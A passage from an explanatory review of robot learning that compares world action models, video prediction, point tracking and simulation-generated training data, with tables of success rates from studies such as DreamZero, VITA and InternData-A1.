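The network named the action correctly in 25.88% of test clips after ordered training and in 22.15% after shuffled training. Guessing among the 174 possible answers would be right less than 1% of the time. Most of the network's ability to recognise actions evidently came from the contents of the frames, and that part didn't help the robot. High accuracy on a video task is therefore a poor sign that a model has learned something useful for control.

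The two point-tracking studies got opposite results on whether a policy should predict images as well as motion. On three familiar tasks, FloMo succeeded 91% of the time when it predicted only motion and actions, and 51% when it also had to predict video. Guan and colleagues' model succeeded in 15% of real trials when it predicted tracks without images, and in 57.5% when it predicted both. One possible reason is that FloMo starts from a large video generator that has already learned what objects look like, while the other model has to learn most of this during its own training.

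In another experiment, Collins and colleagues gave a model the true future of a scene, either as motion or as video, and had it work out the robot's actions. With 1% of the robot data, the model's error was about 22% lower with motion than with video. With 10% or more, the difference almost disappeared. Predicting motion may therefore help most when robot data is scarce, which is also when human video would be most valuable.

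### From raw video to a training signal

The position paper *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* discusses the still missing step of turning video into training signals a robot can use. In each of the main comparisons, people or software had to do this.

| Study | Added to the video | Robot data for the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | Hand positions, written descriptions of each step | Large varied collection, plus the most similar task |
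| Collins and colleagues | 3D paths of points | About 14 hours |
| Park and colleagues | Hand movements, task labels | 253 simulated demonstrations in the main test |
| Dai and colleagues | Action categories | 100 simulated demonstrations |
| Guan and colleagues | 2D paths of points | 50 demonstrations per task on the real arm |

Tracking points is the easiest of these steps to automate because it needs no labels and works on ordinary video. But the tracking software's errors end up in the training data, and Collins and colleagues report noisy paths when objects are often hidden from view, as they are by hands in most video of people at work.

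The people in the Physical Intelligence study also repeated each task as a teleoperator would, rather than going about their day, and kept their hands in view of the camera. Reviewers rejected about a tenth of the recordings. Figure's users, who film themselves doing chores, may be much less careful. Kareer and colleagues write that using such everyday recordings effectively in pretraining will take more work.

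## Robot trials of models that predict video and actions together

World action models, or WAMs, are built from pretrained video generators, which have already learned from far more footage than anyone is likely to label with hand positions. Engineers train such a generator further on robot recordings until it outputs motor commands along with the video. If the generator can already generate video of a shoelace coming undone, it only has to learn from the robot data which commands make the gripper pull that way. FloMo is a WAM that predicts motion instead of ordinary video.

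The best-known WAM is DreamZero, which Nvidia released in February 2026. Ye, Ge and colleagues (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026) built it on Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a still image and a description. They added only small components that take in the robot's joint positions and handle its actions. Yuke Zhu, who proposed the data pyramid, was one of the project's leaders.

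### How DreamZero chooses its actions

The model splits the problem in two:

p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

Here "video" means the next images from the robot's cameras, and "past" means the earlier images and the current joint positions. The first factor is a video predictor, like P in the formulas for passive video, and the second is an inverse dynamics model, like D. The instruction appears only in the first factor because the predicted video is assumed to show everything the instruction requires.

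A single network handles both factors at once. During training it receives the next stretch of a robot recording, blended with random noise:

blend = t × recording + (1 − t) × noise

The recording includes both images and actions, and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict the difference between the recording and the noise. To control a robot, it starts from pure noise (t = 0) and adds the predicted difference in small steps, which produces a video and the matching actions together.

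Each round covers 1.6 seconds, or 48 commands at 30 per second. After the robot carries out a round, the real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's memory. If the predicted video put a cup a centimetre too far to the left, the next round starts from where the cup really is, so errors in the video don't accumulate from round to round. The robot can still drift off course, as it can with any policy trained on demonstrations.

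Speed was the main engineering problem. At first, the model took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, because it needed 16 steps, each using all 14 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues let the robot keep moving while the model planned the next round, split the work between two processors and reused results from one step to the next. They also trained a version called DreamZero-Flash to produce clean actions while its video is still mostly noise, so it needs only one step. Together, these changes cut the planning time to 150 milliseconds.

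That is how DreamZero reaches its advertised 7 Hz, which means that the robot makes a new plan about seven times a second, while its arms receive commands much more often. The speed may reduce accuracy somewhat. On a table-clearing task, the model completed 83% of the work with four steps, at about three plans a second, and Flash completed 74% with one step. The standard errors are 6 and 10 percentage points, so the true loss could be close to zero or twice the measured 9 points. DreamZero also needs two of Nvidia's GB200 data-centre processors, while VLAs can run at over 20 Hz on consumer graphics cards. Smaller WAMs are narrowing this gap. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* describes a 4-billion-parameter model from the Cosmos 3 family that runs at 15 Hz on a computer inside the robot.

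### Trials in new places and on new tasks

DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of teleoperation, which Ye and colleagues recorded on AgiBot's two-armed G1 robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. They tried to avoid repetition. Operators chose three chores from a printed sheet and did them one after another, in episodes that averaged 4.4 minutes and contained about 42 subtasks. When a chore reached 50 episodes, the team removed it from the sheet, and operators had to think of new chores.

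The team then tested the robot in different buildings with different objects. The tests included ten tasks that had appeared in the training data, such as wiping up a spill or folding a shirt, and ten that had not, including ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. A task counted as new if the training data lacked that combination of motion and type of object, so folding socks was new to a robot that had only folded shirts. Each model attempted each task eight times.

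The team also trained a separate DreamZero model for a single Franka arm, using the public DROID data set, and tested it on 20 tasks whose verbs did not appear in that data. All the figures below measure task progress, which gives partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka arm, new tasks | 49% | 33% |

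On the AgiBot robot, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA. Its scores varied a lot by task, with 85.7% on removing the hat and 59.2% on shaking hands. The VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them some credit on tasks they had no chance of finishing.

The Franka trials also counted complete successes, which were much rarer. Each model attempted 20 new tasks twice. DreamZero completed nine of its 40 attempts (22.5%), compared with five (12.5%) for Nvidia's own VLA, GR00T N1.6, and three (7.5%) for π0.5. A difference of four successes in 40 attempts could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that DreamZero gets further into new tasks is stronger than the evidence that it finishes more of them.

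DreamZero's failures usually came from errors in the video it generated. Asked to draw a line on a whiteboard, it generated a video of the robot passing the marker from one hand to the other, and the robot then did the same. In another trial, the Franka arm should have opened an oven before picking up some bread. The generated video showed it picking up the bread first, and the arm ended up stuck in front of the oven with the bread in its gripper.

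### Were the baselines comparable?

Ye and colleagues compared DreamZero with two versions of each VLA on the AgiBot robot. The first version started from a model pretrained only on images and text, then trained on the same 500 hours of data as DreamZero. It made almost no progress on either set of tasks. The second version, whose results are in the table, trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots before the same 500 hours. DreamZero outperformed even this version, despite training on much less robot data.

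The team trained all the models with the same batch size and number of steps, but each step takes more computation in a 14-billion-parameter video model than in a smaller VLA. To test whether size explained the performance gap, the team built a 14-billion-parameter VLA by keeping the first half of the layers of a larger vision-language model and attaching a new action module. After a shorter training run on the 500 hours, this VLA scored 0% on the easiest tasks, such as putting fruit on a plate, while DreamZero scored 50% after a run of the same length.

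That rules out size as the whole explanation, but a score of zero on such easy tasks is suspicious. Cutting a model in half may damage it, and a training recipe designed for repeated demonstrations may work poorly on such varied recordings. Black and colleagues also found that π0.5 did significantly worse without data from other robots, so 500 hours may be too little for a VLA. If so, DreamZero's advantage comes from video pretraining, which replaced thousands of hours of robot data.

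The VLAs in this comparison are also no longer the strongest. Ye and colleagues did not test π0.7, which usually succeeded on the new tasks in its own evaluation. That result shows that VLAs can succeed on new tasks, but not which model is better, because the two evaluations used different tasks.

### Varied recordings, borrowed video and a new robot

Three further experiments are more directly relevant to how much teleoperation a WAM needs.

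In the first, Ye and colleagues replaced the 500 varied hours with 500 hours of repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks. Progress on easy tasks in new places fell from 50% to 33%. The standard errors were 6 and 4 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The team suggests that the generator can already predict what usually happens next and mainly has to learn inverse dynamics, which requires many different movements in many different situations. Like the earlier experiments on variety, this result supports giving operators more varied work.

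The second experiment added video without motor commands. The team filmed people doing nine of the new tasks, eight times each, for a total of 12 minutes. They also recorded 20 minutes of a different two-armed robot, YAM, doing the same tasks. DreamZero then trained further on a mixture of its original data and one of these two sets of footage. From the added footage, it learned only to predict video.

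| Added video | Progress on the nine tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 7.6 points |
| 12 minutes of people | 54.3% | 10.4 points |
| 20 minutes of another robot | 55.4% | 9.5 points |

The human video gave a relative gain of 42%, which is a lot for 12 minutes of filming. But if the errors in the two measurements are independent, the 16-point gain has a standard error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance. Some of the gain may also have come from extra training steps, which the model without added video did not get. Training that model for the same number of extra steps on the original data would show whether they did contribute. Collins and colleagues got a weaker result when they trained DreamZero themselves for their comparison with FloMo.

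In the third experiment, the AgiBot version of DreamZero learned to control the YAM robot from 30 minutes of what the team calls play data, 55 recordings covering 11 tasks. It could then pick up and place objects that weren't in those recordings, such as a teddy bear and a pumpkin. Ye and colleagues show examples of this but don't report a success rate. Both robots have two arms with two-finger grippers. A hand with five fingers would probably need more data, because many more combinations of joint movements can produce similar pictures.

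### Planning with V-JEPA 2

V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model from the physics tests, instead predicts how an action changes the scene. Its developers pretrained it on web video and then trained it to make these predictions with 62 hours of robot data. The task is forward dynamics, the function F, except that the model predicts its own encoding of the next image rather than the image itself.

Such a model doesn't output an action, so the robot has to search for one. It considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and chooses the sequence that ends closest to the goal:

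best actions = the sequence that minimises distance(F(current state, actions), goal)

Ye and colleagues note that V-JEPA 2 could plan manipulation tasks zero-shot in this way. One advantage is that the robot data doesn't have to show the task being done well. A recording of a gripper knocking over a cup is as useful for learning F as one of it picking the cup up.

However, the search takes time each time the robot needs a new plan, and it works only if distance to the goal is a good measure of progress. For instance, a half-folded towel may look less like the finished fold than a crumpled towel of about the right size, so a long task would need intermediate goals. DreamZero avoids the search by generating a video of the task and the actions together from an instruction in words. It used about eight times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2, but this is weak evidence about which method learns more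 efficiently because nobody has tested the two on the same tasks.

### DYNA-2, Praxis-1 and the rankings

DreamZero used 12 minutes of human video, while DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August, was pretrained on more than a million hours of egocentric video and no robot data. DYNA-2 learned to predict the next frame and the next action, then needed a few hours of training data for each new task or robot. With 13 minutes of such data, it could twist open a bottle cap with a pair of five-fingered hands.

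The company reports that robots did better across 15 tasks as it added human video, without reaching a plateau. On precise manufacturing tasks, more pretraining alone raised success from 20% to between 80 and 90%, with the same task data. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, by topicqueue, reports that the experiment ranged from a thousand to a million hours of video. It also describes a similar result from the Chinese company JD over a much narrower range of about 5,300 to 53,000 hours.

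Dyna Robotics also compared DYNA-2 with its own earlier VLA, DYNA-1. Both completed 99.9% of their tasks, but DYNA-2's work met the customer's quality standard 1.55 times as often. At a customer's site where neither model had trained, 87% of DYNA-2's work passed, compared with 46% of DYNA-1's. The company says it matched the training steps and data sets. If it matched only the data for each task, the million hours of video could explain the difference just as well as the change from a VLA to a WAM. Whatever the cause, this comparison of robots doing paid work shows that equal success rates can hide large differences in quality.

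Runway, a company known for video generators, released a WAM called Praxis-1 on September 30, 2026. Runway's *Praxis-1 is now available* describes a model that learns how objects behave from large-scale video and then needs fine-tuning for each kind of robot. Anyone can download the model and use it commercially, so other laboratories can measure how much robot data the video saves.

Independent rankings would help, since developers ran most of these trials themselves. The most relevant is RoboArena, which Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes as a distributed test of general-purpose policies on real robots. Nvidia also runs a simulated test, RoboLab, and reports that it ranks policies in much the same order as RoboArena. The small Cosmos 3 policy ranked 17th in RoboLab, succeeding 15 to 27% of the time depending on the category of task, while GR00T N1.6 ranked 19th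 with 3 to 10%. So a WAM can outperform an older VLA and still be far from the top. DreamZero also outperformed GR00T N1.6, but that is less impressive given GR00T N1.6's low ranking.

### Does the robot need to predict the video first?

Most WAMs differ from each other in so many ways that it is hard to tell which design choices matter. For *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built a system at Stanford that let them change one choice at a time. (A different WAM project, *OpenWAM* (2026), has the same name.) They started from Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and trained it on 14,640 hours of video without action labels. About half of this video came from simulation, and only 221 hours came from a collection of videos of people going about their activities.

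They then trained four versions to output actions. One predicted the video first and worked out the actions from it, one did the reverse, and one generated both together, as DreamZero does. The fourth also produced both, but neither prediction could influence the other. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, all four averaged between 96.8% and 98.6% success after training on demonstrations of the tasks. Two of them also ran on a pair of real arms that toasted bread, finished a small Rubik's Cube and sorted cups. The version that predicted the video first scored 92.1%, and the one that generated both together scored 91.9%.

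For tasks with demonstrations, using a predicted video to choose the robot's actions makes little difference, but training on video matters much more. On LIBERO's longest tasks, the video-first version succeeded 97.8% of the time after the robot-video training and 68.4% when it started from the original Wan2.2. That 29.4-point gap combines the effect of the video with that of a change that made the generator work strictly forwards in time.

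New tasks were harder for the video-first version. Without further training, it succeeded in 10.5% of trials on four LIBERO tasks outside its training set. Yu and colleagues then tested whether adapting only the video predictor would be enough. They paired the predictor from a model trained on demonstrations of each new task with an inverse dynamics model that had never trained on those tasks. The inverse dynamics model's success depended on its training data and its inputs.

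| Training data | Also receives instruction and history | Only current state and predicted video |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 44.5% | 21.5% |
| Demonstrations and alternative actions | 47.0% | 84.0% |

The team collected the alternative actions by resetting the simulator to a moment in a demonstration and having the robot do something else. Many of these movements accomplished nothing useful, but the model still learned from them how commands change the picture, which it could not learn well from successful demonstrations alone. The instruction and history probably hurt because the model could use them to infer the action from the familiar task instead of from the video.

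Forward dynamics gave similar results. Yu and colleagues tested whether a model's prediction of an action's outcome matched the true outcome better than it matched the outcomes of 15 other actions from the same starting point. Guessing would be right 6% of the time. A model trained on demonstrations was right 21.1% of the time, and one trained on alternative actions was right 71.3% of the time. This is some of the clearest evidence for the complaint that demonstrations teach a robot too little about how the world responds to its actions. It also suggests that the remedy is more varied robot movements, which video of people can't supply.

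### Convincing videos that a robot cannot follow

The strongest evidence against world action models (WAMs) comes from *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, an October 2026 study from Renmin University of China and the company Meituan. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) separated the video predictor from the inverse dynamics to find out which of the two fails on new tasks.

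They first trained an inverse dynamics model called AoE on 9,637 hours of data, a little over half of it from real robots and most of the rest from simulation. AoE receives two images and the robot's current position. For each arm, it outputs where the gripper starts and ends in the picture, how much closer to the camera it moves, how it turns and whether it closes. A formula based on the camera's position converts this into a movement in space. Because AoE describes movement relative to the camera, it doesn't have to learn a new coordinate system for every robot.

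Zhao and colleagues then kept AoE fixed and changed the images it received. On LIBERO tasks that were absent from the training data, replaying the recorded actions succeeded 72.3% of the time. When AoE had to infer the actions from the recorded images, the success rate was 57.0%. With generated video, it was 0.4% for Nvidia's Cosmos and 0.3% for Wan2.2, although both generators had trained on other LIBERO tasks. Even when a task counted as a success if any of 50 tries worked, Cosmos reached only 5.9%.

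The main problem was the generated images, not AoE. The team selected 300 cases in which the recorded actions worked and the gripper was visible to the camera. AoE succeeded on 93.7% of these with recorded images and 2.0% with generated ones. A separate method that calculated the gripper's position geometrically succeeded on only 3.0% with the generated images.

Human raters judged 77% of the Cosmos videos plausible and thought the robot had completed the task in 67.5%, but only 0.5% led to success when the simulated robot followed them. The generators had used much of their capacity on the background, while the grippers looked flat, had impossible fingers or did things that contradicted the scene.

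Zhao and colleagues tested this diagnosis by editing short clips. In recorded clips, shifting the area where the gripper meets the object by just four pixels reduced success from 75.5% to 23.0%, although raters still found 86.0% of the edited clips plausible. A similar edit to the background left success at 72.5%. They also pasted parts of the real images into generated clips.

| Repaired part of the generated clip | Success |
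|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Background | 3.0% |
| Gripper | 18.5% |
| Area where gripper and object meet | 32.0% |

A video generator's realism is a poor guide to its usefulness for robots, because viewers hardly notice small errors that can make a robot fail. If a generated video shows a gripper closing a few millimetres from the handle of a mug, a robot copying that movement misses the mug. V-JEPA had similar trouble with contact between objects in the physics tests.

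### Penalising the errors that matter

An ordinary video generator learns to match its training video everywhere in the picture. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty, called the VITA loss, for errors that would change the robot's action. The fixed AoE model examines the generated image and the recorded one. Writing A for AoE's output,

VITA loss = ‖A(generated) − A(recorded)‖² + ‖A(generated) − true action‖²

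averaged over the training data. (The real A is AoE's prediction at an intermediate stage of turning noise into an action, and the target is adjusted to match.) Training then changes the video generator to reduce this loss, while AoE stays the same.

The first term shows why this directs attention to the gripper. For a small error Δ in the image, it is roughly

‖JΔ‖²

where J measures how much AoE's answer changes when each pixel changes. A wrong colour on the wall barely changes the inferred action, so it costs almost nothing. An error at the fingertips can cost a great deal.

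These results on unseen tasks show a large effect. RoboTwin is a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and the figures are for its harder version.

| Source of the robot's actions | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded actions | 72.3% | 70.0% |
| AoE with recorded images | 57.0% | 60.7% |
| AoE with Wan2.2 video | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| AoE with Wan2.2 video after VITA | 47.0% | 40.4% |
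| AoE with Cosmos video | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| AoE with Cosmos video after VITA | 51.7% | 36.4% |

On LIBERO, VITA closed most of the gap between generated and recorded images. The generator might have learned to exploit quirks of the inverse dynamics model AoE instead of drawing better grippers, so the team also tested the Wan2.2 videos with two other such models. On a version of LIBERO with altered lighting, backgrounds and camera angles, VITA raised success from 1.8% to 26.8% with one and from 0.9% to 30.8% with the other, so the improvement is mostly in the videos.

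Another experiment suggests how much teleoperation VITA could save. Cosmos without VITA reached 43.4% when it trained on 25 demonstrations of each test task and 54.2% with 50. With VITA and no demonstrations of those tasks, it reached 51.7%. The two experiments used different starting models, but VITA seems to have helped about as much as a few dozen demonstrations per task.

It also depends on a good inverse dynamics model, which needs a lot of robot data. Even when given recorded images, AoE succeeded only 1.7% of the time after training on 500 hours of data, compared with 57.0% after about 9,500 hours. In one test, a WAM trained with VITA did worse than the same model trained without it until AoE had been trained on somewhere between 3,500 and 5,000 hours of data.

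### Why DreamZero can work when generated videos fail

Nvidia's robots made progress on new tasks by predicting video, while Zhao and colleagues' simulated robot almost never succeeded. Part of the difference comes from how the results were measured. DreamZero's 39.5% is task progress, and with the Franka arm it fully completed new tasks 22.5% of the time. In LIBERO, a robot that reaches the right object but fumbles the grasp gets no credit. The table lists results on new tasks only.

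| System | Robot | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | Real AgiBot | Progress | 39.5% |
| DreamZero | Real Franka arm | Progress | 49% |
| DreamZero | Real Franka arm | Complete success | 22.5% |
| Yu and colleagues' video-first model | Simulated | Complete success | 10.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulated | Complete success | 11.2% |
| FastWAM with VITA | Simulated | Complete success | 23.6% |
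| Cosmos and AoE | Simulated | Complete success | 0.4% |
| Cosmos with VITA, and AoE | Simulated | Complete success | 51.7% |

FastWAM, a WAM that learns video and actions in one model, is the most useful link between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the same kind of LIBERO data and tested it on unseen tasks, where it succeeded 11.2% of the time, far more often than a generator with a separate inverse dynamics model. FastWAM uses what it learned from predicting video but doesn't generate video while it controls the robot, so a badly drawn gripper can't affect its actions.

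Joint training is probably not the only reason for the difference. FastWAM and DreamZero both use new images of the real scene as they work, with DreamZero replacing its predicted images with real ones every 1.6 seconds. Zhao and colleagues' separate system follows a video generated from the starting image, so if the first grasp fails, the video continues as if it had worked. No experiment has isolated the effect of using new images. An easy test would be to have the separate system generate a new video from the real scene every second or two.

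Predicting video and actions in separate stages can also work well when the video is good enough. Yu and colleagues' separate inverse dynamics model reached 84.0% once the video predictor had trained on the new tasks. With VITA, Cosmos and AoE even did better than FastWAM, perhaps because AoE had learned from thousands of hours of robot movements, while FastWAM learned its actions from the LIBERO demonstrations. Improving the video around the gripper may therefore help a robot handle new tasks more than merging the two models would.

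Testing on real robots rather than in simulation could have helped or hurt DreamZero. Real kitchens look more like the web video that the generators learned from, but they also vary more than LIBERO's tidy tables. DreamZero's generator was also large, and size mattered in Nvidia's own tests. A version with 5 billion parameters made 21% progress on easy tasks, compared with 50% for the full model, and more often predicted impossible events.

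The two groups got different results, but both found that the predicted video was the weak point. DreamZero's robots usually did what the video showed, and AoE worked well when the images were real. Better video generators should therefore lead to better robot policies, provided they improve the parts of the video where the gripper touches the object.

All of these systems still need robot data, but operators could record many kinds of movement instead of demonstrating every chore. In the Stanford experiments, some of the most useful recordings showed a robot that wasn't performing any particular task.

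## Training in simulation and in generated worlds

Yu and colleagues could collect those aimless movements easily because their robot was simulated. A simulator can also produce ordinary demonstrations without an operator, including the motor commands and contact forces that human video lacks. However, the simulated physics may be wrong.

### How a simulator makes a demonstration

A physics engine stores the shape, mass, position and speed of every object in a scene, and moves the scene forward a few milliseconds at a time. At each step, it

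1. adds up the known forces, such as gravity and the push of the robot's motors
2. finds the places where objects touch
3. calculates contact forces that stop the objects from passing through each other, with friction limited to the friction coefficient times the pressing force
4. updates every speed and position.

Engineers call the program for the third step the contact solver. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* sums up the whole calculation as

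next state = f_sim(state, command, e)

where e stands for settings such as mass. Real objects follow some other function, f_real. Roboticists use the term sim-to-real gap for the mismatch between the two functions, and also for the loss of performance it causes when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real robot.

The engine calculates what happens, but something else has to control the robot. *InternData-A1* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used short programs for this. The "pick" program chooses a grasp and outputs three gripper positions: just before, during and just after the grasp. Motion-planning software fills in the joint movements between them. The simulator then runs the sequence, and the pipeline keeps it only if it succeeds. No person has to check, because the software has the position of every object. To build a longer task, such as making a sandwich, people list several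 of these programs in order.

The pipeline also changes the scene from one episode to the next, a technique called domain randomisation. Tian and colleagues tilted the cameras by up to 5 degrees, varied the lighting and the table, and swapped objects for others of the same kind. If the training scenes vary enough, a real kitchen may fall within the range of variation the policy was trained on.

Engineers can randomise physical properties too. Take the 0.2 kg block from the earlier grasping example. Two fingers can hold it if each presses with a force of at least

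N = mg / 2μ

Suppose the simulator varies the friction coefficient μ between 0.25 and 0.75. The force needed to hold the block then ranges from about 4 newtons at the lowest friction to 1.3 at the highest. A policy that can't tell how slippery the block is must always press with about 4 newtons to succeed in every episode. It will then also hold a real block whose friction is unknown, provided the true value lies in that range. This grip is tighter than most blocks need, which is fine for wood but might damage a ripe tomato.

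### Why it works for walking

Robots already learn to walk in simulation. In March 2025, the humanoid maker Figure said it had put a digital copy of its robot into a physics simulator and had the copy learn there, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*.

Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a common two-phase recipe. A "teacher" policy learns by trial and error with access to almost all the information in the simulator, including the terrain, the friction and any pushes. A "student" policy then learns to imitate the teacher using only what a real robot can sense, such as the recent history of its joint angles. A slippery floor changes how the joints move, so the student can adapt to it without measuring friction.

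Walking suits this approach because the manufacturer knows the robot's body well and the feet touch little besides the ground. Small errors also matter less in walking, since a foot that lands a centimetre from its target can still carry the robot. Flying suits the approach too, because a drone in flight touches only air.

Goldberg accepts that simulation works for walking, flying and backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Contact between the edges and surfaces of the gripper and the object keeps changing, materials deform slightly, and friction depends on microscopic details of the surface. All of this is very hard to measure, let alone model. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

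### Policies with no real robot data

Goldberg published this objection in August 2025. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most direct test since then because its policies trained on no real robot data. The team generated 1.7 million demonstrations for two kinds of robot, using a library of more than 200,000 virtual scenes. Scripted planners controlled the robots and retried failed grasps, and the team added random noise to the planners' commands. The recordings therefore show how to recover from small errors, which cloned policies often fail to do.

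The team then tested a real Franka arm on picking up and placing objects in four settings at two institutions.

| Policy | Robot data | Success in 120 real trials |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated only | 79.2% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | Simulated only | 46.5% |
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours of real-world data | 39.2% |

MolmoBot's 40-point lead over π0.5 is far too large to be chance. Most of it seems to come from MolmoBot's newer vision-language model and other design changes, although the paper attributes it to the data. MolmoBot-Pi0 (middle row) also learned only from the simulated data, but it has the same architecture as π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It beat π0.5 by just 7 points, which could easily be luck with 120 trials each.

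MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on simulated data, still clearly outperformed π0 itself, which had learned from more than 10,000 hours of real recordings. However, the test favoured simulation, because MolmoBot's demonstrations for this arm were all of picking and placing, while the π models have to cover many other skills.

Opening doors was harder. A version of MolmoBot trained only for this task succeeded in 77.7% of simulated trials. On a real two-armed robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults disrupted these trials, so the gap between simulation and reality may be smaller than these results suggest, but nine trials are too few to show that the method works.

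When the MolmoBot team added virtual environments but kept the number of demonstrations at 50,000, the robot barely improved at picking things up, whereas new environments helped a lot in the experiments on human-collected data. More demonstrations from the same environments did help. The team suggests that a pretrained vision model already handles changes in appearance, and that variety in shapes and movements matters more. Each real-world result in this comparison came from only 30 trials. Also, a single virtual house contains several rooms, so even the smallest training set was varied.

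### Simulated pretraining against real pretraining

Tian and colleagues covered a broader range of tasks. InternData-A1 contains 630,000 episodes, or 7,433 hours, of four kinds of robot doing 70 tasks, some of which involve cloth or liquids. The simulator treats a liquid as many particles, and the team scanned 20 real garments to get their shapes.

They trained a copy of π0 from scratch on this data and compared it with the official π0, which Physical Intelligence had pretrained on its private collection of real recordings. They then trained both models further on the test tasks.

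| Pretraining | 49 simulated tasks, tidy scenes | Same tasks, cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 23.5% | 2.5% |
| Real recordings (official π0) | 55.0% | 20.0% |
| InternData-A1 | 60.0% | 26.5% |

On five ordinary tasks with real robots, such as sweeping up rubbish, the model pretrained on simulated data scored 6.2 points higher than the one pretrained on real data. With 30 trials per task, that is best read as a tie. The two models also did about equally well on four delicate tasks with a robot new to both: folding clothes, sorting industrial parts, unscrewing bottle caps and zipping a bag. So simulation seems to be a good substitute for real data in pretraining, at least when the model is then trained on real demonstrations of the task.

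The quality of the simulation matters a lot. Pretraining on RoboCasa, an older simulated collection, led to 50.0% success on the tidy simulated tasks, but only 23.3% when a real robot sorted rubbish and 13.3% when it passed a bottle to a person. Pretraining on InternData-A1 led to 90.0% and 60.0% on the same two real-world tasks. Tian and colleagues credit InternData-A1's more realistic images and larger size. But it includes more than 13,000 episodes of sorting rubbish, so the 90.0% partly reflects practice at the same task.

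In a stricter test, the team replaced the real demonstrations entirely. They further trained the model pretrained in simulation on either 200 real episodes of a task or between 200 and 1,600 simulated ones. For sorting rubbish and wiping a stain, 200 simulated episodes worked about as well as 200 real ones. Flipping a moving package and picking the object named in an instruction took around 1,600 simulated episodes to match 200 real ones. On six more tasks, 500 simulated episodes and no real ones gave success rates from 50% for making a sandwich to 87% for closing a microwave. The simulated camera positions and robot joints had to match the real ones closely, but the virtual room didn't.

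Simulation is much cheaper, even at eight simulated episodes for each real one. Tian and colleagues put the cost at under $0.003 per episode, so 1,600 episodes cost less than $5. A machine with eight consumer graphics cards produces 209.7 hours of data a day, so about 1,300 such machines could produce Yao's 100 million hours in a year. That would cost roughly $25 million, compared with $50 billion for real robots at Paxton's guess. However, the simulated data would cover only the same 70 tasks.

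More episodes of the same kinds of task would probably add little. When the team left out the pick-and-place episodes, 31% of the data, success in cluttered scenes fell from 25.0% to 22.5%. Leaving out the episodes with doors, lids and drawers, only 12% of the data, lowered it to 19.5%. A later model, *InternVLA-A1* (2026), combines the same collection with real robot data and human video, giving the simulated data 64% of the weight in pretraining.

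Goldberg's objection was therefore too broad. Many everyday tasks tolerate a slightly wrong contact force, because a gripper's fingers close until they meet the object and a policy can try again. The objection is stronger for fine work. The MolmoBot team worked only with rigid objects and things with hinges or slides, and Tian and colleagues say that tying shoelaces and threading a needle are still hard to simulate. Success rates of 50 to 87% are also well below what a customer would accept.

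### Copying a real task into a simulator

If a general simulator isn't accurate enough, engineers can build one for a particular task, measure how the real objects behave and adjust the simulation until it matches. They train the policy in this simulation and then run it on the real robot. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine* (2026) describes such a system from SceniX, a robotics company that World Labs acquired in July 2026.

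The team records the robot, its surroundings, the objects and some demonstrations of the task, then reconstructs them as an interactive scene. To check the reconstruction, it runs the same sequence of commands on the real and simulated robots and compares how the objects move. It then varies the lighting, clutter, camera position and physical properties to create thousands of versions of the task.

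Goldberg would expect some of the tasks to fail. One robot threaded a flexible power cord around a refrigerator, and another plugged and unplugged cables. Others moved test tubes into tight spaces or separated pencils from a pile. World Labs says the policies trained with no real-world data and each of these robots ran for an hour without help. An hour of cable handling is good evidence that simulated contact can be accurate enough for such tasks. But World Labs sells the technology and reports no success rates over repeated trials, so it's unclear how many policies failed before these five worked.

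The company published more evidence on using simulation as a test. At each stage of training, it tested policies for passing a cube between two hands in 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. Policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they tended to fail with the cube in the same places in both. This is useful even if the simulated and real success rates don't match, because a laboratory needs about 900 real trials of each policy to distinguish reliably between one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 85%. Most robot experiments in this field use far fewer.

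Building the copy used to take a lot of skilled work, which is one reason Zhu counted scene-building as a limit on simulated data. AI agents are starting to do this work. In *DemoFoundry* (2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra starts from a picture of the scene and an instruction. It reconstructs the objects, imports a model of the robot and writes a program for the task, then runs the program and corrects the code until the task succeeds. The program looks up where the objects are, so it still works after the pipeline rearranges them. A video model then makes the result look realistic. Cléo, an agent from December 2026, builds the simulation, generates the data and trains the policy without any human demonstrations of the task.

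Other systems start from a video of a person. *DexAgent* (2026) turns one video into a simulated robot movement, adapts it to many starting positions and runs the same automatic checks on each new version. It also erases the person's hands from the video and inserts the simulated robot, so the background in the training images is real.

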